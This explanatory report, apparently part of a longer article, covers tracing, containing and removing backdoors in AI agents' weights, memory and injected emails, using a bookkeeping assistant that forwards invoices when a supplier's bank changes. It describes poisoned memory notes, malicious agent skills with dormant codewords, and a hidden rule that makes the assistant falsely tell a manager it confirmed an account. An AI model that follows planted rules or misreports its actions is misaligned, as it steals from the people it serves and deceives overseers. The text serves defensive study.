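To find out who planted a weight backdoor, an investigator can trace the model's lineage, the series of versions and datasets used to build it. Once the firm knows that a change of bank triggers the behaviour, it can test the earlier versions with that trigger. If the public original behaves normally and the bookkeeping version forwards invoices, the rule probably entered during the bookkeeping training. The suspects are then the person who ran that training and anyone who supplied data for it. The lineage doesn't show whether the publisher planted the rule or unknowingly bought poisoned examples from a contractor. Matsuoka also warns against treating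 a model's country of origin or brand as evidence of a backdoor, since people anywhere can modify and republish a model.

For a memory-level backdoor, the best evidence is a log of every write to memory, including the session and document that led to it. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) works through a case in which an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent mistook it for a user preference, saved it and later ran it. An investigator could trace the deletion to the memory entry, and the entry to the outside message that created it.

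That second step is possible only if the old records still exist. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, notes that writing untrusted content to memory turns an attack on a single run into a long-term provenance problem. The stranger's note was in memory for three weeks before the assistant used it. If the firm keeps its logs for only two weeks, it may find the note but never learn who sent it.

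An injection usually takes the fewest steps to trace, because the page or email that contained the instruction also caused the harm. The mail server's records may show which account sent an email, but not who was using the account. A criminal who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox can send email that passes every technical check. On a web page, the malicious line may be in a comment that the site's owner never read.

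As Matsuoka notes, the person who profits may be neither the one who planted the rule nor the one who triggered it. In the memory version, the invoice may have gone to a fraudster who had paid the stranger for access. Someone could also frame a business rival by planting a rule that sends it stolen files. The firm should therefore record the evidence for each of the three roles separately.

The best public evidence on linking attacks to an actor comes from the skills that users install from public sites. For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January of that year. Automated checks flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious. Two reviewers examined those independently, and the team then confirmed 157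 as malicious.

One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%). Its skills impersonated 85 different brands, but every one contained the same 26 lines of text, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials. All but two combined credential theft with a script downloaded from elsewhere, a pairing that appeared in only 5 of the other 72 malicious skills. This is strong evidence that the 85 had a common source, but it doesn't establish who that was. Liu and colleagues deliberately withheld account names.

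The total of 157 is a minimum, because each test run lasted no more than 60 seconds. When the researchers rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks they had missed, and 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't fired in that time. The confirmed cases included two skills that stayed dormant until they received a particular codeword, which fits the definition of a harness-level backdoor. Both came from public registries, not a laboratory. The study isn't evidence of hidden rules in any model's weights.

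Other studies of skills support looking at shared material before account names. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found attackers republishing the same malicious skill under new authors, which can make one operation look like several. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from public repositories and concluded that they came from a few large campaigns. Of these skills, 86.3% used the same trick, a fake component that the user must install first. But copycats can borrow a trick or a template, so a shared server is better evidence. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found several skills with different cover stories that installed malware by the same method and contacted the same internet address.

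## What removes each kind, and what brings it back?

The accounts firm can stop the next invoice from leaving without knowing who planted the rule or where it is, but it has to find the rule to remove it. Security teams call stopping the invoice containment and removing the rule eradication. Containment should take minutes, while eradication may take weeks.

### Containment

The same steps contain all three kinds because they limit what the assistant can do, whatever prompts it to act. Matsuoka recommends revoking the agent's credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, turning off automatic forwarding and synchronisation between agents, and making shared storage read-only. Without the email password, the harness can't send the invoice, whether the request comes from the weights, the stranger's note or the white text. Turning off synchronisation keeps the note from reaching assistants in other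 offices while the firm looks for it.

The firm should copy the memory, the context and the logs before it changes anything, since the replay test depends on them. The contained assistant still has the rule, so if someone restores its password too early, the firm could lose the payment on another invoice at the next change of bank.

### Replacing a model and its copies

If the rule is in the weights, the surest repair is to stop using those weights. The firm could go back to the original public model, check that it behaves normally when a supplier changes banks, and retrain it for bookkeeping on trusted examples. If the rule is in an adapter that is still a separate file, detaching the adapter is enough.

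The firm also has to withdraw everything made from the bad model. Matsuoka warns that adapters, compressed versions and offline copies may stay in service after the firm withdraws the model. Searching for the model's hash won't find them, because compressing a model or merging it with another changes the hash. The firm needs a record of which models came from which. Without one, it may overlook a compressed copy on a laptop in a branch office.

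Retraining costs money, so the firm may prefer to keep the model and fine-tune it on clean examples, but this does not reliably remove the backdoor. In the loss formula given earlier, clean examples add terms only to the first sum, where no context contains the trigger. A model that still forwards invoices when the trigger appears can fit those examples well, so the training does not directly penalise the rule. Any weakening of the rule is a side effect of other changes to the weights. *Sleeper Agents* showed that such rules can also survive safety training.

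In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma and Qwen. Clean fine-tuning reduced the average attack success rate from about 99% to 69% on Gemma and 65% on Qwen. The standard deviation between backdoors was more than 40 percentage points. The method worked well on some backdoors and hardly at all on others, and a firm that doesn't know the trigger can't tell which result it got.

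Even knowing the trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. Kim and colleagues also inserted the trigger into ordinary prompts and trained the models to answer normally. The backdoors' average success rate fell to about 30%, but one that put a secret key into computer code still worked on 84% to 92% of triggered prompts, probably because the training prompts were general instructions rather than requests for code. Similarly, a bookkeeping model that had learned to ignore "new bank" in casual conversation might still react to it in a supplier's email.

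### Cutting a rule out of the weights

Specialised methods do better. Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly once someone has identified the trigger. It compares the model's average activations with and without the trigger, and the difference gives a direction $b$ associated with the backdoor. It then changes the matrix $W$ through which a layer adds to those activations:

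$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b$$

After the edit, $b^\top W' = 0$, so the matrix no longer changes the activations along the backdoor's direction, $b$. $R$ holds four directions that the model uses when it refuses harmful requests, and the formula leaves the matrix's output along these unchanged. This protection is needed because $b$ overlaps with them. In one test, removing $b$ without this protection raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, while the full method raised it by 6.

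NEEDLE cut average attack success to 1.7% on Gemma and 5% on Qwen, and the models lost less than 1% of their general ability. A rival method, CROW, cut it to 5% on Gemma, but the model lost about 15% of its ability and gave harmful answers far more often. NEEDLE worked least well on backdoors that made the model refuse, where attack success remained as high as 15.5%. None of the tested backdoors made an agent use a tool, so the results may not carry over to the invoice rule.

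In practice, somebody has to find the trigger before retraining the model to remove the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines the two steps for models that fill in blanks across a whole text instead of writing from left to right. A detector recovers the trigger, which then guides a short retraining on 512 clean prompts. Across twelve groups of tests, average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of quality.

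Other methods try to remove a rule whose trigger nobody knows. Targeted latent adversarial training (2024) pushes a model's internal activations towards bad behaviour during training and trains it to behave well anyway. According to Matsuoka, this improved removal in the models tested but gives no general guarantee. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), the defender adds known backdoors to the model and then removes them, and the unknown one largely disappears too. The average attack success rate fell to between 3% and 6% on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

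In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied when removing one backdoor also suppresses others. They trained models containing several backdoors to ignore a single trigger. In one Llama model, removing any one of the triggers for German, all-capitals or lower-case output also suppressed the trigger for French. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no effect. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. The transfer seems to depend on whether removing each backdoor requires similar changes inside the model, which a defender can't check for a backdoor nobody has found.

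Even a low remaining rate of backdoor behavior may be too high. Suppose a repaired bookkeeping model still forwards an invoice on 5% of bank changes, and the firm handles 40 changes a year. If the changes are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%. These methods are therefore most useful when the firm can't replace the model.

### Restoring a memory

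A poisoned memory is easier to edit than a set of weights, but it also holds entries the firm wants to keep. The first step is to quarantine the suspect entries, which preserves them as evidence but stops the harness from retrieving them.

The firm might then restore one of its weekly backups of the memory. Suppose the assistant had saved the stranger's note on 3 March and first acted on it on 20 April, a longer delay than in the original example. The last clean backup would date from 1 March, and the seven later ones would all contain the note.

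| Repair on 20 April | Genuine memory lost | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the 1 March snapshot | 50 days | Removed |
| Restore the 19 April snapshot | 1 day | Comes back with the snapshot |
| Delete only the note | None | Survives in any summary or skill made from it |
| Delete the note and everything derived from it | Genuine material in the deleted summaries, until the firm rebuilds them | Removed, if the records of what came from what are complete |

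More frequent snapshots would recover only two of the 50 days. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the whole memory at every write and lets a user ask for an earlier version in ordinary language. With it, the firm could restore a clean version from 3 March, just before the assistant saved the note. The other 48 days came after the note, so every later snapshot contains both the genuine memories and the rule.

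To keep those 48 days, the firm has to remove the note by provenance, and finding every copy is hard. By 20 April, the assistant may have worked the note into a monthly summary of office procedures and a skill for handling supplier emails. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* by hiding random codes in 50 conversation histories. After they deleted the original records, the agents could still reveal the code from a summary in about 20% of cases, the same rate as without deletion. In most of the other cases, the summary had never included the code. Rewriting, deleting or redacting the summaries as well brought the rate to zero. A rule about invoices would be harder to erase than a random code, because the assistant can reword it in a summary.

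Summaries also make memories harder to trace to their source. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that memory systems often drop phrases such as "a user noted" and state a tentative claim as fact. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summarising toxic text removed the obvious signs but preserved its influence on the agent. The paper therefore recommends cleaning material before the agent summarises it. After such changes, the firm could miss the summary if it searched the memory for the stranger's name or original wording.

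*MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes following recorded links from the bad entry to everything made from it, and withdrawing all of it before repairing anything. The method then rebuilds what it can from the remaining material and returns an entry to use only after testing it. Six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected entries in use after a source was deleted, corrected or made obsolete. With complete records, MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design.

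Missing records quickly spoil this result. When Zhao and colleagues dropped 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. One missing link can hide everything made from the entry beyond it. The figures roughly match

$$1 - (1 - p)^{19}$$

where $p$ is the share of links missing, as though the search could reach a typical entry only through 19 unbroken links. This is a rough fit to the results and not part of the method, but it shows why a firm that has recorded 99% of its links may still have a serious problem.

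Deleting everything connected to the note can also remove valid information. The monthly summary, for example, may describe a genuine payment procedure that the firm's contracts support independently. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps such entries and reruns only the steps that affected the faulty answer. In 150 constructed cases, this corrected the answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 40.7% for emptying the memory. But 26.6% of the corrected cases failed again when the agent received the same request with the repaired memory. Rerunning most of the steps cut this to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls. Outdated records caused most of the difficulty, and 78.1% of those cases failed again, so the average probably overstates the problem for a planted rule.

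If the firm asks the assistant to clean its own memory, the result depends heavily on the combination of harness, memory system and model. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 such combinations with a general request that didn't identify the bad entry. On average, the agents removed the malicious rule in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they removed it and kept all the required genuine memories in only 56.1%. The success rate by this stricter measure ranged from 21% to 93%. One memory system, A-MEM, produced both extremes, depending on the harness and model.

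Recovery is more likely when an investigator has already identified the poisoned entry. In the *MemPoison* benchmark, deleting the entry from the store and searching again restored normal behaviour in more than 90% of the responses it had corrupted. *memorywire* (2026), a common format for agent memory, comes with a recovery tool that automates part of this work. The tool removes entries that came from untrusted sources and quarantines those from trusted sources if they look like commands. The firm can preview each change and, by default, restore what the tool removes. But a summary that restates the stranger's remark as a plain fact might pass both checks if its recorded source is the assistant.

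Many firms won't have tools to roll back a change. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 published works offered any way to do so.

### After an injection

In the email version, the assistant needs little repair. The firm closes the session, deletes the email from the mailbox so that no later search retrieves it, and blocks the sender.

The assistant's actions need more attention. In this version, an impostor sent the announcement, and the assistant updated the supplier's bank details before forwarding the invoice. If the firm cleans up the assistant but leaves the new account number in the supplier's record, its next payment may go to the impostor. The firm can restore the old number, but it can't recall the invoice, so it has to warn the real supplier.

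The firm should also check whether the assistant saved anything while the email was in its context, by comparing the memory, startup files and hooks with copies from before the session. OWASP describes an attack on Claude Code, called MemoryTrap, in which the effects of one approved installation could last through new sessions, other projects and a restart of the computer. If the comparison shows a new note, the firm also needs to repair the memory.

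### The wrong repair

Each repair works on one part of the system, so a mistaken diagnosis can leave the rule untouched.

| Repair | Rule in the weights | Rule in memory | Instruction in the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | Removed | The new model reads the old note and may follow it | The next malicious email may work |
| Clear the memory | The rule survives and the firm loses its genuine notes | Removed | The next malicious email may work |
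| Delete the email and block its sender | Another supplier's notice triggers the rule | Another supplier's notice triggers the rule | Stops this email and sender |

A wrong repair can look successful for a while. If suppliers change banks at random, about once every two months, there is a 61% chance that none will do so in the month after the repair. In that case, the system will send no invoices out that month even if the repair failed. To test the repair properly, the firm should run the repaired system in a sandbox, repeatedly send it a notice about a new bank, and check that it never tries to send an invoice out.

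Some agents train an adapter on their saved records, so a poisoned note can end up in the weights as well as the memory store. Zhao and colleagues tested an adapter trained on records that had since become invalid. Repairing only the adapter left 83.4% of later actions using outdated information, because the stored copies remained. Repairing only the store fixed that, but the adapter still reproduced most of the content that should have been removed. Repairing both stopped later actions from using outdated information and eliminated most of what the adapter had still reproduced.

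### How a removed rule comes back

Even a correct repair can fail if the firm reconnects the assistant to something that still contains the rule. An assistant in another office may have a copy of the note and sync it back. A colleague's agent may pass on the instructions again, as in AgentWorm. A leftover startup hook can rerun malware, as in Mini Shai-Hulud. The stranger's original email may still be in an archive that the assistant searches.

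Matsuoka therefore recommends using a protected source to rebuild every part that can change, and rebuilding memories from records that show their origin instead of restoring the whole database without checking it. The firm should replace its passwords and test the system before reconnecting it, then restore network and messaging access in stages. At least one backup should be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can edit its backups can damage the clean copy.

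### If outside rules limit the agent, does location still matter?

A serious objection to all this work is that a program outside the model could check each action against fixed rules, and then it might not matter whether a bad request came from the weights, the memory or an email. The program only has to decide whether this invoice may go to this address, which is much easier than deciding whether a model contains a hidden rule. If it allows invoices to go only to addresses in the supplier register, it stops the theft in all three versions. Matsuoka leans towards this view and argues that a firm should aim not to depend on trusting the model or its context.

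CaMeL and Progent are two working examples. CaMeL separates the instructions that control the agent from the untrusted data it reads, and restricts where each piece of data may go. For example, a supplier's email can provide an account number but can't add a step that forwards an invoice. Matsuoka reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents exposed to prompt injection, while keeping its security guarantee. An unprotected agent would probably fail some of the remaining tasks too, so the protection reduces task completion by less than that figure suggests. Progent lets a developer write detailed rules for tool calls and enforces them outside the model. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo and two other sets of attacks, including AgentPoison's poisoned memories. Both designs take work to add to an existing agent, and someone has to write the rules and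 update them when the business changes.

These systems are the best protection available against a rule nobody has found, but the rule's location still matters. Their guarantees depend on every action passing through the checks and on the designers correctly deciding which inputs to trust. If the designers trust the assistant's memory, the stranger's note can influence what the assistant does. If the model that plans the work has a weight backdoor, the plan may be malicious, although the limits on its actions still apply.

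An attacker can also use actions that the rules permit. The assistant has to edit supplier records to do its job, so a hidden rule could make it enter the thief's account number, and the firm would then send the money itself. The assistant could also tell a manager that it had confirmed the new account with the supplier. A check on tool calls wouldn't examine that message because it is only text.

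Blocking an action also leaves the rule in place, and the agent may still pass it on, as in the AgentWorm tests. A weight backdoor that fails under one harness may work under a more powerful one, for example if the firm later lets the same model make payments or relaxes the limit on where invoices can go. A firm that relies on outside limits alone has to keep them strict enough to block the action for as long as it uses the infected model or memory.
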